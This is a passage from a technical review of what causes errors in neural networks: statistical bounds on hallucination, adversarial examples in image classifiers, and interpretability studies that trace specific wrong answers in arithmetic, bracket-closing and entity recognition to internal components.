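The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements that it accepts as a judge and how often those statements occur in the training distribution. Ordinary next-word training tends to make δ small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would lower the loss.

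Suppose a model learns from text that states the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. There are 1,000 valid statements and, with 364 wrong dates per person, 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays. For the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just under the cut-off of 1/364,000. As a judge, it therefore rejects those 200 true statements, which are 20% of the valid half and 10% of the whole mixture. It accepts no false ones. The 800 statements it accepts make up 80% of the text and 80% of its output, so δ is zero. The inequality gives

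err ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197.

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, so the bound is nearly exact here.

If the same model instead said "I don't know" for the 200 people, it would make no errors. But the training text always gives a date, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. The theorem therefore shows that a model can't both match its training text closely and avoid false statements about facts it can't work out. It doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable.

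### Facts seen once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many facts are missing from a model's knowledge, which nobody can count directly. If 20% of the items in a large sample appear exactly once, the chance that the next item will be new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues apply this to arbitrary facts such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only had next-word training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays seen once indicate how many others the model has never seen, and aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

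The full theorem subtracts error terms that matter for small datasets. With N training examples and a share sr of facts seen once,

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

for birthdays, with at least 99% probability. If sr is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is 18% for 100 million examples but under 8% for one million.

The result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. The theory also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. This is true of birthdays, but a model can often work out the capital of an invented-sounding district from its name, or a chemical's properties from its formula.

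Other errors have a different source. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is one, and DeepSeek's reasoning model got it right after spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a poor model rather than a missing fact, and note that the network receives the word as the chunks D, EEP, SEE and K. An account of what happens inside the network is likely to be much more informative about this error than the statistics.

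### Tests that reward guessing

Further training after the next-word stage could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

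They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would score 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 on average by answering, so it should decline. At 95%, it would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

The arithmetic is correct, and developers do compete on these tests, but this shows only that there is an incentive to guess. Measuring how much this incentive contributes to hallucination would require training two copies of a model that differ only in how they are scored.

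The two arguments predict that models will get obscure facts wrong more often than famous ones, and that they will guess when they should decline to answer. They can't explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered 15 June, or why the instruction to answer only if it knew had no effect, because the theorem applies to any model trained this way, whatever its parts. A mechanistic account would complete the explanation by showing how the network produced that date and why it didn't decline. Researchers have traced some internal causes of false factual answers. But if the true birthday was never in the training data, studying the mechanism won't reveal a part that should have supplied it.

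### Fragile patterns in images

In an adversarial error, a change that people can hardly see makes a classifier give the wrong answer, even though the information needed for the right one is still in the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that the classifier is responding to real information that people can't see. The "features" in the title are patterns in the image, not directions in the activations.

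Take a task with two labels, y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A pattern f(x) is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of [ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A faint texture might average +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using the texture because it improves accuracy on ordinary photographs. But an attacker who can shift the texture by 0.3 either way can move the average to −0.2 in cats and +0.2 in dogs, so that it points to the wrong animal.

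To test whether such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training photograph until a standard classifier gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the photograph to match. In one version, they chose the same wrong label for every photograph in a class, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". To a person, the whole dataset looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this dataset and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10, it got 43.7% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

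A classifier that had learned what people see in those pictures would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong. The trained classifier beat guessing, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also holds for real cats. When the wrong labels were random instead of fixed, accuracy was 63.3%. Gabriel Goh replied that some visible content may have leaked into the version with random labels, and found that this could produce a small amount of accuracy. His objection doesn't apply to the version with fixed labels, where visible content can only mislead the classifier.

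### Bugs after all?

Preetum Nakkiran showed that fragile patterns don't explain every adversarial error. He made alterations that fool one network but not others, and a classifier trained on the altered inputs learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that many adversarial errors come from the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the exceptions "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

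Other papers dispute what the fragile patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) judges the patterns by more than accuracy on one task. It argues that if they were as useful as ordinary patterns, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, and it concludes that they are not real features.

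Ilyas and colleagues tested a prediction of their account. If networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns, an attack computed for one should fool others. They trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet50. The better a design learned from those images, the more often attacks on the ResNet50 also fooled ordinary networks of that design.

For a single altered dog, though, the account doesn't identify which pattern changed or how the change reached the output. Some researchers have looked for the answer in superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting features share neurons. (*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, whose final activations have 4,096 dimensions but must distinguish over 128,000 tokens.) The features'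 directions then can't all be at right angles, so they interfere. If feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, the network reads feature j as

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j), summed over all other features i.

Suppose 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1. In an ordinary photograph of a dog, perhaps two of them have strength 1, which adds only 0.2 to the reading for "cat". The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.5. An attacker who raises all 50 to 0.3 adds 1.5, and the network responds as if there were a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes that researchers demonstrated such attacks in toy models in 2022, and argues that the unwanted activations can build up from one layer to the next.

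This is the beginning of a mechanism, and it is compatible with the explanation from the data if networks trained on the same data tend to arrange their features in similar ways. Patterns in the data would then explain why an attack carries over to other networks, and interference would explain how it works in each. If the overlaps were instead an accident of one network, a second network trained on its errors should learn nothing useful from them. Nakkiran found this for his alterations, but in the relabelling experiment the second network did learn. The data don't explain Nakkiran's errors, so a mechanism would have to explain them on its own.

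Ilyas and colleagues also argue that as long as a network relies on patterns people can't perceive, an explanation of its decisions can't be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people. If they are right, researchers could trace an adversarial error to the exact features that produced it and still be unable to say what those features represent.

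## Mechanisms found behind particular wrong answers

In arithmetic, researchers can often say exactly what a neuron responds to, such as an even number or a result between 150 and 180, whereas the faint textures behind many adversarial errors have no obvious meaning to a person. That makes arithmetic a good place to trace wrong answers to the parts of a network that produce them. Researchers have also closely studied missing closing brackets in code and invented facts about unfamiliar people.

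### How a network gets 158

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models complete short calculations such as "226 - 68 =". Most of the results concern Llama 3 8B, which treats each number below 1,000 as a single token. The model therefore has to produce "158" in one step rather than digit by digit.

They looked for the important components by activation patching, for example by copying one component's output on 21 + 17 into a run on 226 − 68. The component matters if this makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. If P is a probability before the patch and P\* is the same probability after it, the effect is

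½ × [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ].

Suppose the patch lowers the probability of 158 from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.002. The first fraction is 1 and the second is 2, so the effect is 1.5.

Very few attention heads matter. Three of them help with all four operations, and each copies either the first number, the operator or the second number to the position of the equals sign. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, the MLPs at that position turn these items into an answer. A probe can read the answer with high accuracy only at that position and only from about layer 16 onwards.

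To check this circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the activations of everything outside it with averages. Let N be the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any answer. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (N_circuit − N_none) / (N_full − N_none),

where N_none is the value when averages replace every component. The result was 0.96 on average and 0.90 for multiplication, the hardest case. This is a high score, but F doesn't count right answers. A circuit that ranks 168 slightly above 158 can still score close to 1.

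The next step was to look inside the MLPs. Each MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …,

where a₁ is the first neuron's activation and v₁ is a fixed list of numbers that raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. One neuron in layer 24 is strongly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. On 226 − 68, it therefore favours 158 along with about thirty other numbers. Other neurons respond to the first number being even, or to the last digits of the result. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, and these often pass information to later layers without favouring any answer themselves.

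As a simplified example of how such neurons can produce the right answer together, suppose one neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, a second adds 1 to every number with a 5 in the tens place, and a third adds 1 to every number ending in 8. The logit of 158 then rises by 3, and no other number's rises by more than 2. None of the three neurons subtracts, and none could single out 158 by itself.

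Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of the total, are enough for high faithfulness. This gives 3,200 neurons over 16 layers for each operation, and an automatic procedure matched 91% of them to at least one simple rule. A neuron counted as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60% of the calculations the neuron helped most. The researchers chose this cut-off by hand, balancing false matches against missed ones, so the 91% depends partly on their judgement. They could not recognise a pattern in the remaining neurons.

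Ablations support the claim that the model uses these rules. Switching off all the neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on the calculations it covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other calculations fell less. These results are roughly what one would expect if several rules contribute to each answer. In a second test, the researchers used only the numbers in a calculation and its right answer to predict which neurons should matter, and switched those off. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of them per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons lowered it much less.

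### What goes wrong in the bag

Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. After explaining how it gets these right, Nikankin and colleagues investigated why it fails on the rest by comparing 50 calculations it got right with 50 it got wrong.

They conclude that the calculations fail mainly because the matching neurons give too little support to the right answer. A neuron for even numbers, for example, might not activate on one particular even number, or it might activate but barely raise the right answer's logit. To measure this support, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its effect on the right answer and added up the results. The total was a little lower for the failed calculations. They had first suspected that too few rules apply to these calculations, but the failed ones had slightly more matching neurons on average.

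In the simplified case above, support for 158 would be weak if the neuron for 150 to 180 did not activate. Then 158 would get only 2, the same as 58, 258 and every other number ending in 58, so any small disturbance could determine the answer.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in support was slight, and any mechanism would produce a similar one, since a right answer with a lower logit is more likely to lose to a wrong one. The model also fails more often at multiplication than at addition, so a random sample of its errors probably contains a larger share of multiplications than a random sample of its successes, which may account for some of the difference. Because the researchers measured only the support for the right answer, the analysis can't explain why the model wrote one wrong number instead of another.

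A deeper limitation is that Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuit using only calculations that the model got right. They did this to exclude anything not responsible for correct answers. But a circuit found this way could easily miss a neuron that matters only when the model goes wrong, say by promoting the answer 168 on a handful of subtractions.

### Carrying the one

Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read numbers one digit at a time may work differently. Qwen3-4B is one such model, and *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines its mistakes on 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the sum from left to right, so before it writes a digit, it has to estimate the carry from the columns it hasn't written yet.

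Wen and colleagues define a quantity called the carry potential. If r₁ is the total of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the total in the column after that, and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11 and there are no more, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. If they add up to 19 and 9, Φ is 1.99 and the carry is still 1, but only just.

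They propose that the network holds a noisy version of this number,

Φ̂ = Φ + ε,

where ε is random with an average of zero, and then rounds the noisy number down. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. At 1.51, it will practically never push the number past 2. At 1.99, it will do so about 42% of the time, and the model will write a digit that is one too high. The account therefore predicts that errors should be common when Φ is close to a whole number and rare in between, which is what Wen and colleagues found. It also predicts which wrong digit the model will write.

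The activations are also consistent with this explanation. In the last layer, they form a cluster for each digit and are arranged by carry within each cluster. Most errors lie in the sparse regions between clusters. However, Wen and colleagues infer the carry that the model "used" from the wrong digit, so the match between that carry and the digit is not evidence. Where the errors occur is stronger evidence, because Φ depends only on the numbers in the problem.

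They also corrected many of the errors. Probes read the column total and the carry potential from the activations, and a program checked whether these matched the digit the model was about to write. This shows that the activations still contain good information about the carry when the answer is wrong. But the program computes the corrected digit outside the network. A more direct test would shift the carry signal inside the network from 1.99 to 1.5 and see whether the model then writes the right digit.

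Other work gives the noise account some independent support. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) proposes that a model makes an error independently, with the same probability p, at each "close carry" (the paper's term). A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 74% if p is 2% and n is 15. The errors of several models often fit this pattern on sums with exactly 15 close carries, as they should if the noise at each carry is separate.

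When small Qwen3.5 models multiplied numbers in *Close enough?* (2026), their errors in the tens column were 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the correct digit than an odd one. Wrong digits chosen at random would be an odd distance away slightly more often, because every digit has five others of the opposite parity and four of its own. Noise in a carry should mostly produce errors of one, so it can't explain this pattern. A bag of rules could explain it if a rule for odd and even numbers worked well while the rules that fix the size of the digit did not. Nobody has yet shown that these models contain such a rule, and *Close enough?* reports only the pattern of errors.

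### Accepting a wrong sum

Models also fail to notice wrong sums that someone else has written. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short word problems with solutions, then had them judge whether each solution was valid. Some solutions contradicted themselves, for example by saying that 5 + 8 = 13 and then that Jane has 16 apples. The weakest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, handled about 60% of these correctly, and the other three handled between 86% and 99%. (To be counted as correct, a model had to reject the faulty solution and also accept a correct version of it.)

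When the same mistake appeared in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16" and "Jane has 16 apples", Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12.4%. The other three models also had serious trouble. Yet all four always gave the right answer when they had to complete "5 + 8 =" themselves.

The circuits that Bertolazzi and colleagues found explain much of this. The circuits rely heavily on "consistency heads", attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the equation with those in the conclusion. These heads attend strongly from one number to the other when the digits match. They don't check the addition, so they don't detect an incorrect sum of 16 when it appears in both places.

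The researchers tested this on the cases the models got wrong. They ran a model on a solution with the same mistake in both places, but replaced the activations of six consistency heads with those from a solution with the mistake only in the equation. They compared this with patching six other heads chosen at random, and concluded that the consistency heads control the verdict.

The model can evidently compute the correct sum, but it seems to do so too late for the consistency heads to use it. Probes could read the correct sum only from the higher layers, while the consistency heads operate in earlier ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore took an activation from layer 22, at the first digit of the stated sum, and added it to the activation in layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on solutions with a mistake only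 in the equation didn't fall much.

This is some of the best evidence for the mechanism of a real error, because the intervention follows from the proposed cause and changes the wrong verdict. It doesn't show how the extra information helps. All the sums in the test lie between 10 and 19, so at the first digit the model already has a prediction for the second one, which is 3 in the example. Adding that prediction to the "6" may make the number look less like 16, and the consistency heads would then detect a mismatch with the conclusion. If so, the repair improves the input to the network's digit comparison, but the network still isn't checking the addition.

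The study covers only single-digit additions in models with fewer than four billion parameters. Its search method is approximate and can miss parts of a circuit. Larger models may check sums differently.

### One good head among many bad ones

A line of code such as "print(str(str(454" needs three closing brackets. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, tested seven language models on lines that needed one to four. Each model has a separate token for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so it has to choose the right token in a single step. All seven were almost perfect with one or two brackets, but not with more:

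| Model | Three brackets | Four brackets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues looked only at what each attention head or neuron adds directly to the final logits. Because a network adds up its components' outputs, they could take one head's output h on its own and multiply it by W, the matrix that the network uses to turn its final sum into logits:

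component's logits = h · W.

They then scored every component in two ways. The first score is accuracy, the share of cases in which the component gives the right bracket token at least as high a logit as any of the other three. For the second, the researchers counted a token as "promoted" if the component gave it at least half of the highest logit it gave any token. They calculated how often a component promotes the right token (recall) and how often a token it promotes is right (precision).

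Most components were poor on both. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 attention heads, 27 were at least 70% accurate on exactly one of the four tasks, six on two tasks, and only one on all four. That one, head 0 in layer 30, was right almost every time, which was better than the full model's average of 96%.

Neurons are particularly limited because each one promotes tokens in a fixed order, which reverses when its activation is negative. In one CodeLlama neuron, the tokens for three and four closing brackets are near the top of this order, and the token for a single bracket is near the bottom. When a line needs one bracket, the neuron's activation is negative, so it promotes the single bracket. When a line needs four, the activation is positive, but the neuron then promotes both three and four brackets, and other components have to separate them.

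Rai and colleagues conclude that the models fail because many unreliable components outweigh a few reliable ones. Suppose one reliable head adds 1.0 to the score for four brackets, while thirty other components each add 0.05 to the score for three. Together the thirty add 1.5, so the model writes three brackets. Doubling the head's output would raise its contribution to 2.0, and the model would write four.

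To try to fix the errors, Rai and colleagues ranked the heads, first by the number of tasks on which each was accurate and then by a combination of precision and recall. They multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which they chose using separate examples. Amplifying only ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both the three-bracket and four-bracket tasks. With up to 60 heads amplified, every model reached about 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on the four-bracket task, and Rai and colleagues couldn't find out why it failed.

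A general push towards longer strings of brackets cannot fully explain the effect of amplifying these heads, because amplifying the same heads by the same factor left accuracy on one and two brackets almost perfect. Amplifying 20 heads also did little harm to general programming. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, Llama 2's score rose from 11.6% to 17.1%, Pythia's rose slightly and CodeLlama's fell slightly from 30.5% to 29.9%.

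The method also helped with arithmetic, though much less. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7% and Llama 3 8B's from 74.1% to 80.1%. GPT-2 XL got every addition wrong both before and after. Amplification can only work if some component already promotes the right answer, and GPT-2 XL may have had no such component.

The experiments show that the models contain heads good enough to solve the task, but they are weaker evidence about which components caused the errors. Rai and colleagues amplified the reliable heads. Suppressing the unreliable components would test the explanation more directly, because it should also restore the right answer if those components caused the errors. In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, so success with one set doesn't show that those heads had been failing.

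Another limitation of the scoring method is that it measures only direct contributions to the output. If a neuron in an early layer miscounts the open brackets and a late head uses the wrong count, the head will look unreliable even though it worked correctly, and the neuron won't appear at all. Components earlier in the chain clearly matter. When the researchers amplified five such heads in GPT-2 Medium along with the ten good ones, accuracy dropped from about 100% to 4%.

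The test lines also used only one template for each number of brackets, and only the three-digit number inside it changed. A head could therefore succeed by distinguishing four fixed patterns without tracking brackets in general. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data may exaggerate their gains.

### A name that seems familiar

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, it apologises and says it has no record of him. Researchers traced the features behind these replies and found that the model declines by default, because a group of "can't answer" features is active for practically any question put to it as an assistant. When a name activates features for well-known people or things, those features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

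Interventions on this switch mostly worked. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Michael Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty. But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. So the features they found are probably only part of the switch.

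Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found something similar in Google's Gemma 2 models, and they saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features chosen from a very large set:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b.

Each d is a fixed direction, each a is the strength of that feature on this input, and b is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero, which tends to make the remaining features easier to interpret.

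They then asked Gemma about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For each feature, they took the share of known names it was active on and subtracted the share of unknown names. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. They selected the feature whose lowest score across the four categories was highest, so that it couldn't be a feature about basketball alone, and they found one for unknown names in the same way. The "known" feature is active on the film *12 Angry Men*, and the "unknown" one on the made-up *20 Angry Men*.

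To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B while adding one feature's direction to its activations. Adding the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline questions about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

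These additions were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they may have put the network into a state that it would never reach on its own. The researchers did compare them with equally large pushes in the direction of random features. Their other experiment is more convincing, because it takes something away from the network and adds nothing. They changed every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, using

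W_new = W − W dᵀd,

where d is the "unknown" direction with length 1. After this, no component could write anything in that direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally uses the direction when it declines to answer.

They also found a way the features could affect answers. In Gemma, certain attention heads move facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the "known" feature increased it. The features had weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

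### Does the switch cause real inventions?

Making a model invent a fact shows that the switch can produce such an error, but not that the errors people meet in practice arise that way. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes one error that the researchers didn't induce. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

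That fits the account well. The name was familiar, so the switch let the model answer even though it couldn't reliably supply the particular fact. But this is a single example, and the switch doesn't explain why the model chose that paper, beyond its being famous and in the right field.

Ferrando and colleagues also ran a separate experiment that comes closer to ordinary errors than their other work on Gemma. They took questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and looked for features that differed between its right and wrong answers. One feature, which also responds to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. It is therefore a fair predictor of errors, and it is active before the answer begins. But, like a probe, it may predict errors without causing them.

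*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) addresses this distinction between steering a model and finding what it uses, and audits the same two Gemma features. The distinction matters here because the strongest result, near-universal refusal, came from very strong steering.

Other recent work suggests that familiarity only partly explains these errors. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares prompts about real and invented people and places. For an invented inventor, the activations contained nothing about the person beyond the name, so the model had no stored fact to retrieve and must have guessed from the rest of the sentence. Its uncertainty was usually higher for invented names, but not always. The model gave a specific height for the real Mount Cook and for the invented Mount Silverhorn with almost the same uncertainty (2.14 and 2.36 on the paper's measure), so a check based on uncertainty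 alone would miss the invented height.

*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) links invented answers to the kind of relation a question asks about, such as a person's first name or the instrument they play. If a model declines one question about an unknown musician but invents an answer to another, a switch that responds only to the musician's name can't be the full mechanism.

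*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) challenges the idea of a single switch more directly. It compares false answers by Gemma 2 models on two tests and finds different internal patterns. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, the models had the facts but retrieved misleading associations, and later processing did too little to suppress them. A question about a common myth usually concerns something familiar, so the answer could be false even if a familiarity switch worked perfectly.

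### Weak support, competition or a misfiring switch

The three kinds of mechanism are easier to compare with a simple quantity, the margin:

margin = logit of the right answer − highest logit of any wrong answer.

The model gives the right answer when the margin, the right token's logit minus its strongest rival's, is positive. Weak support makes the right token's logit too low, and competition makes the rival's too high. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's answer, so only the difference matters, and weak support and competition can be two descriptions of the same failure. Nikankin and colleagues measured only the right token's logit, so their data can't rule out competition. Rai and colleagues measured the difference between the right token and its rivals, but they didn't test whether the components supporting the rivals caused the errors.

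Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by switching off the components that favour the wrong answer. If competition caused the error, the network should then give the right answer. If support for the right answer was too weak, the network should often give a different wrong answer, which might be 58 or 258 in the simplified subtraction.

Correcting a misfiring switch should make the model output "I don't know", as it did in the Karpathy case, because the network may not contain the missing fact. Amplifying a reliable component should instead produce the right answer.

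The studies also differ in how far they tested their explanations on errors that the models made unprompted:

| Study | Real errors examined | Intervention on those errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | 50 wrong calculations | None; the ablations used calculations that the model got right |
| Wen and colleagues | Wrong digits in 10,000 sums | Probes and a program supplied corrected digits |
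| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Wrong sums judged valid | Patching heads or adding later activations changed the verdict |
| Rai and colleagues | Failures on four code templates | Amplifying reliable heads fixed nearly all of them |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Wrong answers about films, cities and songs | None; the steering changed how often the model declined |
| Tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku | One false citation | Suppressing "known" features led to a refusal |

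The explanation of accepted sums has the strongest support, because the interventions changed real wrong verdicts and followed from a specific claim about what the network compares and when. The bracket study corrected more errors but explained them less specifically. For the familiarity switch, the obvious next step is to repeat the Karpathy experiment on several hundred naturally occurring fabricated answers and count how many turn into refusals.

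Most of these accounts do little to predict which wrong answer a model will give. Weak support for 158 doesn't indicate whether the model will answer 168 or 258 instead, and a switch that lets a guess through doesn't determine what the guess is. The carry account is the exception, since it predicts a result that is one too high when the carry potential is just below a whole number and one too low when it is just above.

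## Whether circuits reproduce a network's errors

The arithmetic circuit described above was identified using only calculations that the model got right, so it may lack the parts that produce errors. Running a circuit by itself on inputs that the full network gets wrong shows whether the circuit gives the same wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) did this for two published circuits and for circuits found by several automatic methods. Most of the circuits matched the network's right answers much better than its errors.

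### Naming the recipient

Their most detailed results concern GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The model should continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how the model does this with a circuit of 26 heads. This circuit has become a standard test case.

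The circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it causes three "name mover" heads to attend to "Mary" instead of "John". The name movers then raise the logit of "Mary". The circuit also contains two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, and eight backup name movers, which take over if the main ones stop working.

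To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output over similar prompts that contained three different names, none repeated. They left the MLPs unchanged. In the full model, the correct name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the other name's, and the circuit kept 87% of that difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a new kind of error. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, it should have trouble when both names occur twice, for instance when an extra sentence mentions Mary again. The model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of such prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence instead mentioned the name that was already repeated, the figure was 0.4%. A circuit found by studying how the model does the task therefore successfully predicted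 an error. But Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the model processes these prompts, and the prediction doesn't cover the model's ordinary errors, which occur when only one name is repeated.

### Agreement on right and wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues compare only the logits of the two names and count the higher one as the answer. Let M(x) be the full model's answer to prompt x, C(x) the circuit's answer and y(x) the right one. They define

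correct agreement = P( C(x) = M(x), given that M(x) = y(x) )

error agreement = P( C(x) = M(x), given that M(x) ≠ y(x) ).

The circuit therefore gets no credit for a right answer where the model is wrong. On tasks with more than two possible answers, it also gets no credit for a wrong answer that differs from the model's. This fits the earlier requirement that an explanation name the specific error.

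The model made 884 errors on 100,000 prompts. The published circuit agreed with it on 99.5% of its right answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Overall agreement hides the difference:

0.99116 × 99.5% + 0.00884 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%.

A rule that always named the recipient would do slightly better, at 99.1%, without reproducing any errors. The usual faithfulness score also averages over prompts. The circuit scores 0.956, where 1 means that the circuit separates the two names as strongly as the full model does.

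Automatically found circuits had the same problem. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output hardly changes, EAP-IG estimates each connection's importance from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a switch for every connection. These are the results when averages replace everything outside the circuit:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
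| ACDC, 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All three automatic methods are designed to match the full model's output probabilities, including on prompts the model gets wrong, and none rewards right answers. So the gap can't be due to the search favoring right answers.

Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of the model's errors and only half of its right answers. All four circuits reproduce fewer than half of the errors, so they usually give the right name where the full model gives the wrong one. The published circuit's errors still help predict the model's, since the circuit is wrong on 15.2% of the prompts the model gets wrong and on only about 0.5% of the others. But that 0.5% is roughly 500 prompts, compared with about 134 that both get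 wrong.

### Are the errors just close calls?

A circuit may fail to reproduce a model's errors only because it is an approximation. The errors may be near-ties between answers, which any small disturbance could reverse. If so, the circuit should do just as badly on right answers that were equally close.

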